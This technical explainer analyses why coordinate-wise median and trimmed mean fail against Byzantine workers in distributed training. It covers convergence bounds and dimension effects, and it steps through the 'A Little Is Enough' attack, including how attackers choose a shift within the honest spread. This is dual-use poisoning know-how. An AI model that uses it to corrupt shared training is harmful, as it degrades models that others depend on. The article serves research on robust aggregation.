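# Why coordinate-wise trimmed mean and median fail against Byzantine attacks that stay within the honest spread

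## What do coordinate-wise trimmed mean and median do?

Coordinate-wise median and coordinate-wise trimmed mean are two methods for combining the work of many computers that train one machine-learning model together. Both are robust aggregation rules, which are meant to keep training on course when some of the computers send wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Computer scientists call such a computer *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them pass false messages. For each model parameter separately, the two rules sort the values that the computers sent and ignore the extremes. This works very well against absurd values, but values that look ordinary are harder to handle because of how training works.

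### Training with a central server

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, d, is about 80,000 in a small network for reading handwritten digits and many billions in the largest models. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry measures how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random set of training examples, called a mini-batch, because using all the data at every step would take too much computation.

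In the distributed version there are n workers and one server. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameter vector x_t to every worker. Each worker draws a mini-batch, computes the gradient on it and sends that vector back. The server waits for all n vectors v_1, …, v_n, combines them with an aggregation rule F, and takes a step of size γ_t:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

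This is the model of Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, and much later work reuses it. (In some systems the workers train for a while on their own and return parameters instead of gradients, and in others there is no server and neighbours combine each other's vectors. The same rules apply.)

Honest workers send different vectors because each has drawn different examples. If they all draw independently from the same data, their gradients scatter around the true gradient. Averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation of this scatter by the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 still leaves a tenth of the scatter of a single example. The remaining scatter is the honest spread, with standard deviation σ_j for parameter j and σ for the whole vector, where σ² is the sum of all the σ_j².

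Disagreement among the gradients is therefore normal, and the server has no direct way to distinguish a gradient computed from an unlucky batch from a fabricated one. The processes could check one another's computations by repeating them, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of distributing the work.

### One bad worker against the average

The default aggregation rule is the plain average, and a single Byzantine worker can set it to anything. Suppose the attacker wants the average to equal some vector u. It sends

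$$v_n = n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} v_i$$

and the honest contributions cancel. With ten workers, nine of which send the value 1, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −59. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted average with non-zero weights. The server could give the bad worker a weight of zero, but then it would have to know which worker that is.

Hitting u exactly requires knowledge of the other vectors. Wrecking the model does not, since any sufficiently enormous vector will do.

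The Byzantine model covers all of this by assuming that up to f of the n workers may send any vector, while the server is reliable. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the same work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as possible causes besides malice. The server may know f, but it never learns which workers are Byzantine, and these may change from round to round.

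### The two rules

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define both rules and prove error rates for training with each. For the coordinate-wise median, entry j of the output is the ordinary median of the n values received for parameter j:

$$\mathrm{Med}_j = \mathrm{median}\{v_{1,j}, \dots, v_{n,j}\}$$

For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, sort those n values so that v_(1),j is the smallest and v_(n),j the largest. Drop f from each end and average the rest:

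$$\mathrm{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{k=f+1}^{n-f} v_{(k),j}$$

The trimmed mean equals the plain average when nothing is trimmed. With an odd number of workers, it equals the median when everything except the middle value is trimmed. The trimmed mean requires choosing in advance how many values to trim from each end, while the median has no such setting. If there are more attackers than the chosen number, a huge value can remain after trimming and enter the average.

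Take seven workers, two parameters and f = 2. Workers A to E are honest. F and G are Byzantine and send huge values.

| Worker | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| E | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| F and G, each | 1000 | −1000 |
| **Mean of the five honest workers** | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Plain average of all seven** | 286.4 | −286.1 |
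| **Coordinate-wise median** | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| **Coordinate-wise trimmed mean** | 1.2 | −0.7 |

For parameter 1, the sorted values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 1000 and 1000. The median is the fourth value, 1.1. The trimmed mean discards 0.6, 0.8 and both values of 1000, then averages 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 to get 1.2. Over both parameters, the median returns (1.1, −0.6), a vector no worker sent. This can happen because a coordinate-wise rule computes each entry separately, using whichever workers' values are in the middle for that entry.

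The plain average is useless here, while both robust rules land close to the honest mean but not on it. The trimmed mean gives no weight to either thousand, yet it returns 1.2 where the honest mean is 1.0, because it cut two honest values at the bottom to match the two false ones at the top. The attackers gained nothing by sending such large numbers, since each rule would have returned the same value for parameter 1 if F and G had sent 1.7.

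### Three rules under one name

Papers use "trimmed mean" for at least three different rules, and it pays to check which one an experiment used.

- **Drop the f largest and f smallest values**, wherever they lie, and average the remaining n−2f. This is the rule of Yin and colleagues defined above.
- **Average the n−f values nearest the median.** Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, introduced this one and call it "mean around median".
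- **Average the n−2f values nearest the median.** El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, use it as the last step of a larger procedure, Bulyan.

Here, "trimmed mean" refers to the rule that drops values from both ends, and "mean around the median" refers to the other two rules, which average the values nearest the median. The three rules give different answers for parameter 1 in the example. Dropping both ends gives 1.2. The five values nearest the median of 1.1 are exactly the honest ones, so averaging them gives the honest mean, 1.0. The three nearest are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, which average 0.93. Averaging the nearest five recovers the honest mean only because the false values are far from the median. A rule that keeps n−f values will also keep false ones if they are close enough to the median.

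The choice of variant can determine whether training works. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, propose a variant that computes the trimmed mean and then averages the n−f values nearest to it. They trained a digit-recognition network with 20 workers and replaced six of the gradients with the negative sum of all the correct ones, multiplied by 10²⁰. Phocas performed as if there were no attack, while the ordinary trimmed mean converged to bad solutions. A plausible reason is the lopsided cut in the example above: the false values all point against the gradient, so the honest values discarded from the other end are those that point most strongly along it.

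Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) list the three versions under one heading in *A Little Is Enough*. They believe their attack works similarly on all three, so they analyse and test only the version that averages the n−2f values nearest the median. Their results against "trimmed mean" therefore strictly apply only to that version.

### Breakdown point

The standard measure of this kind of protection is the breakdown point: the largest share of the data that somebody can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays within a finite distance of where it was. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, writes it as follows. Let b(m) be the largest change in the estimate that replacing m of the n data points can cause. Then

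$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{n}\,\max\{m : b(m) < \infty\}$$

One bad point can change the average by any amount, so the average has a breakdown point of 0. The median's breakdown point is ⌊(n−1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 3/7 with seven workers and 4/10 with ten, and it approaches one half as n grows. A trimmed mean that drops f values at each end has a breakdown point of f/n. At least one value must remain to average, so the maximum is the same as the median's breakdown point.

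No rule can tolerate half or more of the workers being Byzantine if adding a constant to all its inputs shifts its output by the same constant. Suppose that half the workers are honest and the other half send copies of the honest values with a million added to each. The server receives two identical clusters a million apart, either of which could be the honest one, and the rule's output can't be near both. Without the condition on shifts, a rule could always return zero and be immune to any number of attackers, which is why *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) excludes constant estimators from the comparison. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, reach the same limit from a newer definition of robustness, which compares the error of the aggregate with the spread of the honest vectors. No rule meets this definition unless n is greater than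 2f.

Some sources put the median's breakdown point slightly above one half. They count the smallest number of bad points that ruins the estimate instead of the largest number it survives, as *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) explains. With seven workers, this gives 4/7 instead of 3/7, but either way the median can tolerate three bad workers but not four.

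Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", and it is rough for training because it rules out infinite errors but doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes ruling out infinite errors as the classical aim of robust statistics. If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median always lies between two honest values, but in the example an output of 0.6 or 1.6 for parameter 1 would satisfy that guarantee just as well as 1.0.

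### Krum and Bulyan

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, is the usual point of comparison. It scores each vector as a whole by summing its squared distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the vector with the lowest score. In the example, where every vector has three such neighbours, the server adopts worker D's vector, which scores 0.71, while those of F and G score about four million each. The score must count only near neighbours because two attackers could exploit a score that counted the distance to *every* vector. One would send a vector remote enough to drag the centre of the whole group away, and the other would send that new centre and be selected. The original proof requires n ≥ 2f+3, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a small modification that works for any f below n/2. In practice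 people tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors, and Bareilles and colleagues cite many papers that do.

Bulyan combines distance-based selection with coordinate-wise trimming. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed it because a vector can be close to the others overall and still have one badly wrong entry, which distances alone don't reveal. The server first runs Krum (or another such rule) repeatedly, setting aside the vector it picks each time, until it has selected n−2f vectors. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages the n−4f selected values closest to their median. The procedure needs n ≥ 4f+3, so two attackers require at least eleven workers, which leaves seven vectors after the first step and three values per parameter after the second. Bulyan thus tolerates attackers making up just under a quarter of the workers, compared with just under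 half for the median.

Krum and Bulyan also take longer to run, because comparing all pairs of vectors takes time proportional to n²d. The coordinate-wise median takes time proportional to about nd on average, as a plain average does. Xie and colleagues consider errors that affect different parameters in different workers' vectors, as a faulty communication link might cause, so that there may be no fully intact vector. Only coordinate-wise rules withstand this kind of damage. The median tolerates it as long as fewer than half of the values for each parameter are bad, whereas Krum returns one of the received vectors, including its bad entries.

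### What the attackers know

Most of the theory assumes an omniscient attacker, which El Mhamdi and colleagues describe as one that sees the full state of the server, the data and code of every worker, and every message on every channel. In each round it can read the honest gradients before deciding what its own f workers will send. It also knows the aggregation rule and can coordinate its workers. It cannot alter the server's state, impersonate an honest worker or delay anyone's messages, so it can influence training only through the f vectors it submits.

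Assuming an omniscient attacker is deliberately pessimistic. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones, but an attack that needs omniscience might never occur in practice. Baruch and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker sees only the data of the workers it controls. That can be enough when all workers draw from the same data. The controlled workers can first compute honest gradients, which the attacker uses to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every parameter across the whole group. Its estimates improve as it controls more workers, and it never has to intercept other workers' messages.

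## What do their convergence guarantees promise?

Yin and colleagues bound the size of finite errors, which the breakdown point does not. They prove that training with either rule brings the model within a certain distance of the best one, and calculate how that distance depends on the share of attackers, the number of workers and the amount of data. Part of the distance is due to the attackers, and longer training does not remove it.

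### What the theorems assume

Each of the n workers has s training examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. A share ε = f/n of the workers is Byzantine. In each round, every honest worker computes the gradient over all s of its examples, which stay the same throughout training. The target x* is the parameter vector with the lowest expected loss over the distribution, so finite data leaves some error even without attackers.

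Both theorems require a bounded region of possible parameters and a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Their main versions also require the expected loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction and so has a single minimum. The assumptions about the gradient of a single example differ between the two rules.

For the median, the variance of that gradient, summed over all parameters, must not exceed some constant V². Its absolute skewness must also stay below a constant κ for every parameter. The absolute skewness of a random quantity X is

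$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|X-\mathbb{E}X|^3}{\mathrm{Var}(X)^{3/2}}$$

Absolute skewness is large when rare, very big deviations account for much of the variation. Unlike ordinary skewness, it isn't zero for symmetric distributions, and for the normal distribution it is about 1.6.

The trimmed mean needs *sub-exponential* gradients, meaning that the probability of a deviation falls at least exponentially as the deviation grows. This is the stronger condition, because it makes every moment finite and not just the first three. Yin and colleagues check both conditions for a linear regression with random inputs of ±1 and normally distributed noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, call these conditions hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. The assumption of identically distributed data is also doubtful when people's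 phones train a model together, one of the settings that motivated the theorems, because different people's phones hold different kinds of data.

### The two rates

With a strongly convex loss and a step size of 1/L, the distance to the best model after T rounds satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|x_T - x^*\| \le \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^{T}\|x_0-x^*\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta$$

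The first term is what remains of the initial distance, and it shrinks towards zero. The second term doesn't depend on T. Δ bounds the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient, and it differs between the two rules. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters,

$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \sim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{1}{s}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed mean}} \sim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

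The term ε/√s is the attackers' contribution. The term 1/√(ns) is the ordinary sampling error of a dataset with ns examples, which would be there without any attack. Only the median has the third term. The sizes of the terms depend on how the data are split, as in this example with a million examples and a tenth of the workers Byzantine:

| Term | 100 workers, 10,000 examples each | 10,000 workers, 100 examples each |
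|---|---|---|
| Attackers, ε/√s | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Sampling, 1/√(ns) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median only, 1/s | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The attackers' term is larger than the sampling term once the number of attackers, f, exceeds √n, where n is the number of workers. With a hundred workers, the threshold is ten attackers. Adding workers at the same share of attackers reduces only the sampling term. The median's extra term is larger than the sampling term when each worker has fewer examples than there are workers.

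For the trimmed mean, the first term is really the trimmed share divided by √s, so cutting more than necessary loosens the guarantee.

### Where the terms come from

The proof for the median turns every disturbance into an error in rank. Take one parameter. Each honest worker sends an average over s examples, and such averages follow roughly a normal distribution, whose median equals its mean. Three things can move the median away from there:

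- The attackers can shift it to an honest value whose rank is off the middle by a share of at most ε.
- With finitely many workers, chance shifts the rank by a share of about 1/√n.
- The averages aren't exactly normal. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the share of them below any given value differs from the normal share by at most 0.4748κ/√s.

Values lie close together near the middle of a bell curve, so a small error in rank causes only a small error in value, proportional to the spread. The spread is proportional to 1/√s, so multiplying it by the third rank error gives the median's 1/s term. Adding workers does not remove this term, because the median across many workers approaches the median of the distribution, which differs from the mean if the distribution is lopsided.

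The same error in rank causes a larger error in value towards the tails, where values are sparse. The constant that converts rank error to value error is about 4 if the three rank errors add up to a third, and about 38 if they add up to 0.49. The guarantee therefore becomes very weak well before attackers make up half of the participants.

The trimmed mean has a simpler proof. Suppose the server drops f values from each end. A false value above every honest one can survive only if the f values dropped above it are also false, which would take f+1 attackers. So any false value that survives lies within the honest range. Let t be the distance from the honest average to the true gradient for this parameter, and r the largest distance of any honest value from it. The trimmed honest values and the surviving false ones can then each distort the sum by at most r, which gives

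$$|\mathrm{TM}_j - g_j| \le \frac{t + 3\varepsilon r}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where g_j is the true gradient. The assumption about tails is there to keep r small, since r depends on the most extreme honest worker. This bound is loose. For parameter 1 in the earlier table of seven workers, with a true gradient of 1.0, it allows an error of 1.2, while the actual error was 0.2.

### The attackers' term is an error floor

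The gradient of an honest worker, as an average over s examples, has a standard deviation of at most V/√s. This is the honest spread σ. With the factor V restored, the attackers' term is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{s}} = \varepsilon\,\sigma$$

up to constants. Each round of training brings the model closer to x* by a fixed proportion and can add an error of up to Δ/L. Once the model is close, these two effects balance, and the remaining distance can be as large as 2Δ/λ. A share of attackers ε can thus keep the model away from x* indefinitely, by an amount proportional to εσ and larger where the loss is flatter.

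Attacks that stay within the honest spread therefore don't contradict the theorem. It allows a bias of order εσ in the same direction every round, and such attacks aim for roughly this kind of bias. Yin and colleagues describe the attackers' influence as bounded and proportional to their share, and consider it unavoidable, though the attacks may surprise readers who take "provably robust" to mean "unaffected".

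They support this with a lower bound. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution, every method has a constant probability of an error of order ε/√s + √(d/(ns)). The ε/√s term comes from the attackers. Two normal distributions whose means differ by about ε standard deviations overlap except for a share of order ε. Attackers who control that share of the values can fill in the difference, so the server receives the same mixture whichever mean is true.

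The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex. At some point in training the true gradient falls to about √2·Δ, but that point may be a good model or a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still decreases in some direction. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that attackers can create a false minimum near a saddle point even when the server uses a robust rule. Their remedy adds random perturbations to the parameters and reaches an approximate true minimum. Even so, if a server's gradient estimates are accurate only to within Δ, no algorithm can guarantee reaching a point where the true gradient is smaller than Δ/2.

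### Errors in many coordinates

The rates above leave out d, and for large models it matters more than anything else in them. Yin and colleagues write it out in the 2019 paper, for the size of the remaining gradient:

| Rule | Attackers' term | Sampling term | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√s | d/√(ns) | √d/s |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | εd/√s | d/√(ns) | none |
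| Iterative filtering | √ε/√s | √d/√(ns) | none |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | ε/√s | √d/√(ns) | none |

Iterative filtering, an estimator from high-dimensional statistics, works on whole vectors. The term in its error bound that comes from the attackers doesn't grow with the number of parameters, d. The median's corresponding term is smaller only when d is below 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, that means fewer than ten parameters.

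The reason for the √d is geometric. An error of size e in each of d coordinates is a vector of length e√d, by Pythagoras' theorem. A rule can be accurate for every parameter separately and still return a vector that is far from the true gradient. (The trimmed mean's further factor of √d comes from the method of proof. The data are fixed and the attackers know them, so the bound has to hold at every parameter vector to which they might steer the model.)

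Zhu and colleagues make the comparison under a single assumption, that the largest eigenvalue σ_max² of the gradients' covariance matrix is bounded. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the gradients vary most. The squared honest spread σ² is instead the sum of the gradient variances over all parameters. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, σ equals √d·σ_max. They cite lecture notes by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt for the result that coordinate-wise rules can then have an error of order σ_max√(εd), while the best high-dimensional estimators achieve σ_max√ε.

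This can happen even without an attacker. Suppose the honest value for each parameter is independently 10σ_max with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. The variance is just under σ_max² and the mean is 0.1σ_max. The median returns zero, and a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 1% of values returns nearly zero. The error is 0.1σ_max per parameter, which over 80,000 parameters gives an error vector of length 28σ_max. The example also shows why the error grows with √ε here but only with ε in Yin's theorems. A bound on the variance alone allows rare large values that contribute substantially to the mean, while Yin's stronger assumptions exclude distributions in which such values matter much.

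The number of parameters also restricts when the median's theorem applies at all. The three rank errors must add up to less than one half, and in the full statement the second one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+ns\hat{L}D)}{n(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

where D is the diameter of the parameter region and L̂ another measure of smoothness. As soon as the logarithm exceeds 1, the number of honest workers must be more than four times the number of parameters. A network with 80,000 parameters would need over 320,000 honest workers. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its bound grows in proportion to d.

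### What the better estimators cost

In filtering, the server looks for a direction in which the received vectors vary too much. If attackers all push the same way, each of their values can be ordinary while their vectors together stand out along one direction. The server starts with equal weights for all vectors and computes their weighted covariance matrix. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below a threshold, the server returns the weighted mean. Otherwise it finds the direction of largest variance, reduces each vector's weight according to its distance from the mean along that direction, and repeats.

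Filtering is slow because the covariance matrix has d² entries. Ignoring logarithms, Zhu and colleagues give a computing time proportional to εn²d³ for filtering and nd for the median or trimmed mean. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and 80,000 parameters, that is roughly 10¹⁸ operations for filtering and eight million for the other two. In their experiments, they split each layer of the model into intervals, of 1,000 parameters each for filtering, and treated each interval separately. This loses some of filtering's advantage, since the errors of K intervals add up to √K times the error of one. For 80 intervals that factor is about 9, still far below the 283 for a fully coordinate-wise rule.

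They report that filtering performed well against every attack they tried on two datasets of small images, while the ordinary trimmed mean failed against two of the attacks. They did not test the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Theoretical computer scientists have found versions of filtering that run nearly as fast as the median, but Zhu and colleagues still list as an open question whether a simple, practical method can achieve the best error rate in linear time.

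### Full gradients and small batches

Yin and colleagues prove their theorems for workers that use all their data in every round, but deep learning uses small batches, which widen the honest spread and leave more room for an attack. In the digit-recognition experiments of Xie and colleagues, 20 workers used batches of 32 from a set of 60,000 images. If each worker had used a full twentieth of the images, 3,000, the spread would have been almost ten times smaller. Small batches increase the median's skewness term even more, because it is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of examples a worker uses per round, while the spread is proportional to 1/√s.

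Yin and colleagues' neural-network experiment was closer to practice than their theorem. Ten workers held 6,000 digit images each and used a tenth of them per round. One worker had wrong labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. Plain averaging reached 94.3% accuracy without the bad worker and 77.3% with it. With the bad worker, the median reached 87.4% and the trimmed mean 90.7%. Both rules helped, but neither restored accuracy to 94.3%, even though the bad worker was not trying to exploit them. The experiment didn't test either rule without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the rules themselves.

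Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee that fits small batches better. It assumes that workers draw fresh examples in every round and that their gradients have bounded variance, with no condition on skewness or tails. It also covers errors scattered over different workers' vectors. They call a rule *dimensionally Byzantine-resilient* if the expected squared distance between its output g̃ and the true gradient g stays below a constant when up to f of the n values for each parameter are arbitrary. Averaging and Krum fail this test. For a trimmed mean that drops f values at each end, with f below n/2, they prove

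$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{g}-g\|^2 \le \frac{2(f+1)(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}\,\sigma^2$$

With 20 workers and six attackers, the right-hand side is about 3.1σ². A single honest worker's gradient has an expected squared error of σ², so a rule can qualify as resilient even if the error it guarantees is larger than one honest worker's. With many workers and a small share of attackers, the bound on the typical error is about σ√(2ε). If the noise is equal in all directions, this is σ_max√(2εd), the same order as the worst case that Zhu and colleagues cite.

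With fresh batches, unlike fixed data, the honest noise is independent from round to round, so it can average out over time, whereas an attacker's steady push does not. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* derives an error that vanishes with more rounds, which seems to conflict with their own lower bound for fixed data. That paper's analysis assumes fresh gradients and the same malicious workers throughout, and it relies on momentum, which carries information from one round to the next. The median and the trimmed mean on their own can't average out noise across rounds, because they treat each round separately.

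## How does "a little is enough" choose its values?

The lower bound of order εσ shows that attackers can mislead any server while staying within the honest spread, but it doesn't give them a practical attack. Baruch and colleagues provide one, known as ALIE, short for "a little is enough". All the Byzantine workers send the same vector, which is the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations in every parameter. A larger z biases the aggregate more if the server uses the false values, but it also makes the server more likely to discard them, so most of the method is about choosing z.

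### Four steps in each round

The February 2019 preprint gives this procedure:

1. Each Byzantine worker computes its vector honestly. For every parameter j, the attacker calculates the mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of these f values.
2. The attacker works out how many honest workers it needs, on top of its own f, to have a majority. This number is q = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
3. It finds the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − q)/n. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.
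4. Every Byzantine worker sends μ_j + zσ_j for every parameter.

The second and third steps are designed to shift the median. If more than half of the values for a parameter are at least as large as the false value, the median is too. The attackers supply f of those values, and the other q must come from honest workers whose batches happened to give unusually large values. The normal distribution gives an estimate of how far above the mean the q-th largest honest value will be.

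The attacker doesn't use the loss or calculate which direction would harm the model. It pushes the value for every parameter upwards, though downwards works just as well because the normal distribution is symmetric. The harm comes from pushing the same way in every round.

The estimates in the first step are rough if the attacker controls only a few workers. If the values are normally distributed, the estimated mean from 12 workers is typically off by 0.29σ_j, and the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth. With 24 workers, the errors are 0.20σ_j and about a seventh. Baruch and colleagues write that the attacker must control a "representative portion" of the workers. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, asked how large that portion is, and the preprint gives no number.

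### The example with 50 workers

Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers. The share in the third step is (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. If the honest values for some parameter have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, all 24 attackers send 1.0 + 1.75 × 0.4 = 1.70.

If exactly two honest workers have values above 1.70, the sorted list consists of 24 honest values, 24 copies of 1.70 and the two large honest values. The 25th and 26th values are both 1.70, so the median is 1.70. The trimmed mean drops 24 values from each end and averages the same two. The mean around the median that keeps n−2f values also averages two copies of 1.70. A minority of the workers has set the output of all three rules to a value 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean.

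However, two honest values above 1.70 are less likely than the formula implies. Dividing by 50 treats every worker as a draw from the normal distribution, but 24 of them are sending 1.70, and only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond it. Four per cent of 26 is about one worker, not two. Counting only honest workers changes the condition to

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-q}{n-f}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43. Another NeurIPS reviewer wrote the condition in this form while asking for clearer notation in the submitted version.

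Even at 1.43, two honest values lie beyond the false one only on average. If the honest values are independent, the chance of at least two is about 60% for any one parameter. At 1.75 it is about 28%, although Baruch and colleagues expect enough honest workers beyond that point "with high probability". Overshooting weakens the attack on the median only slightly. If the false value is 1.70 and only one honest value lies above it, the median is halfway between 1.70 and the largest honest value below it. If no honest value lies above it, the median is the average of the two largest honest values, which is still far above the mean.

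The two versions of the formula give these values for the example and for the settings of the main experiments:

| Workers | Byzantine | Honest workers needed | z, dividing by all workers | z, honest workers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Baruch and colleagues point out that z can grow with the number of workers, because a larger group has more members in the tails. This is true if the attackers remain two workers short of a majority. With 249 attackers among 500 workers, z is 2.65 by the preprint's formula and 2.41 by the corrected condition, which counts only honest workers. But if the attackers' share ε stays fixed below one half, the corrected condition approaches Φ(z) = 1/(2(1−ε)), and adding workers hardly changes z. A share of 20% gives z ≈ 0.32, and 40% gives 0.97.

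### How much harm a steady shift does

Baruch and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They used 51 workers. For MNIST they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and almost 80,000 parameters, for 150 passes over the data in batches of 83. The CIFAR-10 network had seven layers and about a million parameters, and trained for 400 passes. The learning rate was 0.1 and the momentum 0.9, which means that each step also carries over nine tenths of the previous one. (It matters where this happens, because worker momentum is itself a defence against ALIE.)

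With plain averaging and no attack, the networks reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy. These figures, like the others in the preprint, are the highest accuracy on the test images in any round, so they would not show a later decline.

In the first experiment, all 51 workers shifted every value by z standard deviations and the server averaged the results:

| Shift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
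| MNIST accuracy, % | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

No aggregation rule could have helped here, because there were no honest values to recover. The table shows how much harm a steady bias of a given size does once it gets past the server. On CIFAR-10, half a standard deviation was enough to cut accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to task difficulty. They say that workers on the easier task soon agree about the gradient, so one standard deviation is a smaller shift.

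### The attack against each rule

In the next experiment, on MNIST, a minority of the workers (12 of 51) sent values shifted by z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and then the mean around the median (the paper's "trimmed mean"). Plain averaging did best, because the honest majority diluted the shift.

The order was the same on CIFAR-10, where 20% of the workers attacked with z = 1:

| Rule | Reported drop in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
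|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Mean around the median | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The reported drops must be relative, since a network that starts at 59.6% can't lose 66 percentage points. The implied accuracy for Krum almost equals the 20.9% from the first experiment, when every worker shifted its values by one standard deviation, as expected if Krum chose a false vector in nearly every round. Krum's accuracy still dropped by 33% when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine.

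Krum is so vulnerable because the false vectors are identical. Two honest vectors both contain noise, so their expected squared distance is 2σ². If the attacker's estimates are accurate, the expected squared distance between a false vector and an honest one is (1 + z²)σ². This is also 2σ² at z = 1, but each false vector has exact copies at distance zero. With 51 workers and 12 attackers, Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest total. At z = 1, an honest vector scores about 74σ², while a false one, with 11 copies and 26 honest neighbours, scores about 52σ². By this calculation, the false vector's advantage disappears at z ≈ 1.36. However, Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the false vector on MNIST at z = 1.5, so the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

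### Why z was larger than the formula gives

The formula gives a shift of at most 0.60 standard deviations for 12 attackers among 51 workers, but the experiments used 1 and 1.5. Baruch and colleagues started from the 1.75 in their example and went no higher than 1.5, to allow for estimation errors. But the example has 24 attackers, twice as many as the experiments. At 1.5 standard deviations, only two or three honest values are expected to lie beyond the false ones, and the attackers need 14 to set the median.

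The attack worked anyway because false values can enter an average without being the median. With ten attackers among 51 workers and z = 1, roughly the CIFAR-10 setting, the median would be about 0.3 standard deviations above the honest mean if the honest values were normally distributed. The rule averages the 31 values nearest that median, which would typically include all ten false ones. The formula gives a shift at which the attackers can expect to control the median, but a larger shift can still do damage.

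This also weakens the claim that the results carry over to the other variants of the trimmed mean. In the same situation, dropping the ten largest values would remove the six or seven honest values above the false ones and three or four of the false ones. The ordinary trimmed mean would therefore average in fewer false values than the rule in the experiment did. Baruch and colleagues tested neither the ordinary trimmed mean nor the coordinate-wise median.

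For Bulyan, a larger z is easier to justify. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, its first stage, meant to remove suspicious vectors, selects 27. If all 12 false vectors are among them, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44% (the preprint gives up to 48%), and they need only two honest values beyond their own to set the median. The preprint's formula then gives z ≈ 1.45, and the version that counts only honest workers gives 1.11. The second stage averages the three selected values nearest the median, so all three can be false.

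### Does the attack refute the defences?

Baruch and colleagues claim that their attack overcomes all existing defences, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their assumptions. The meta-reviewer (NeurIPS, 2019) called the attack strong and useful, but added that some of the defences may still be robust in their original setting, and asked for a clearer description of what the attacker can do.

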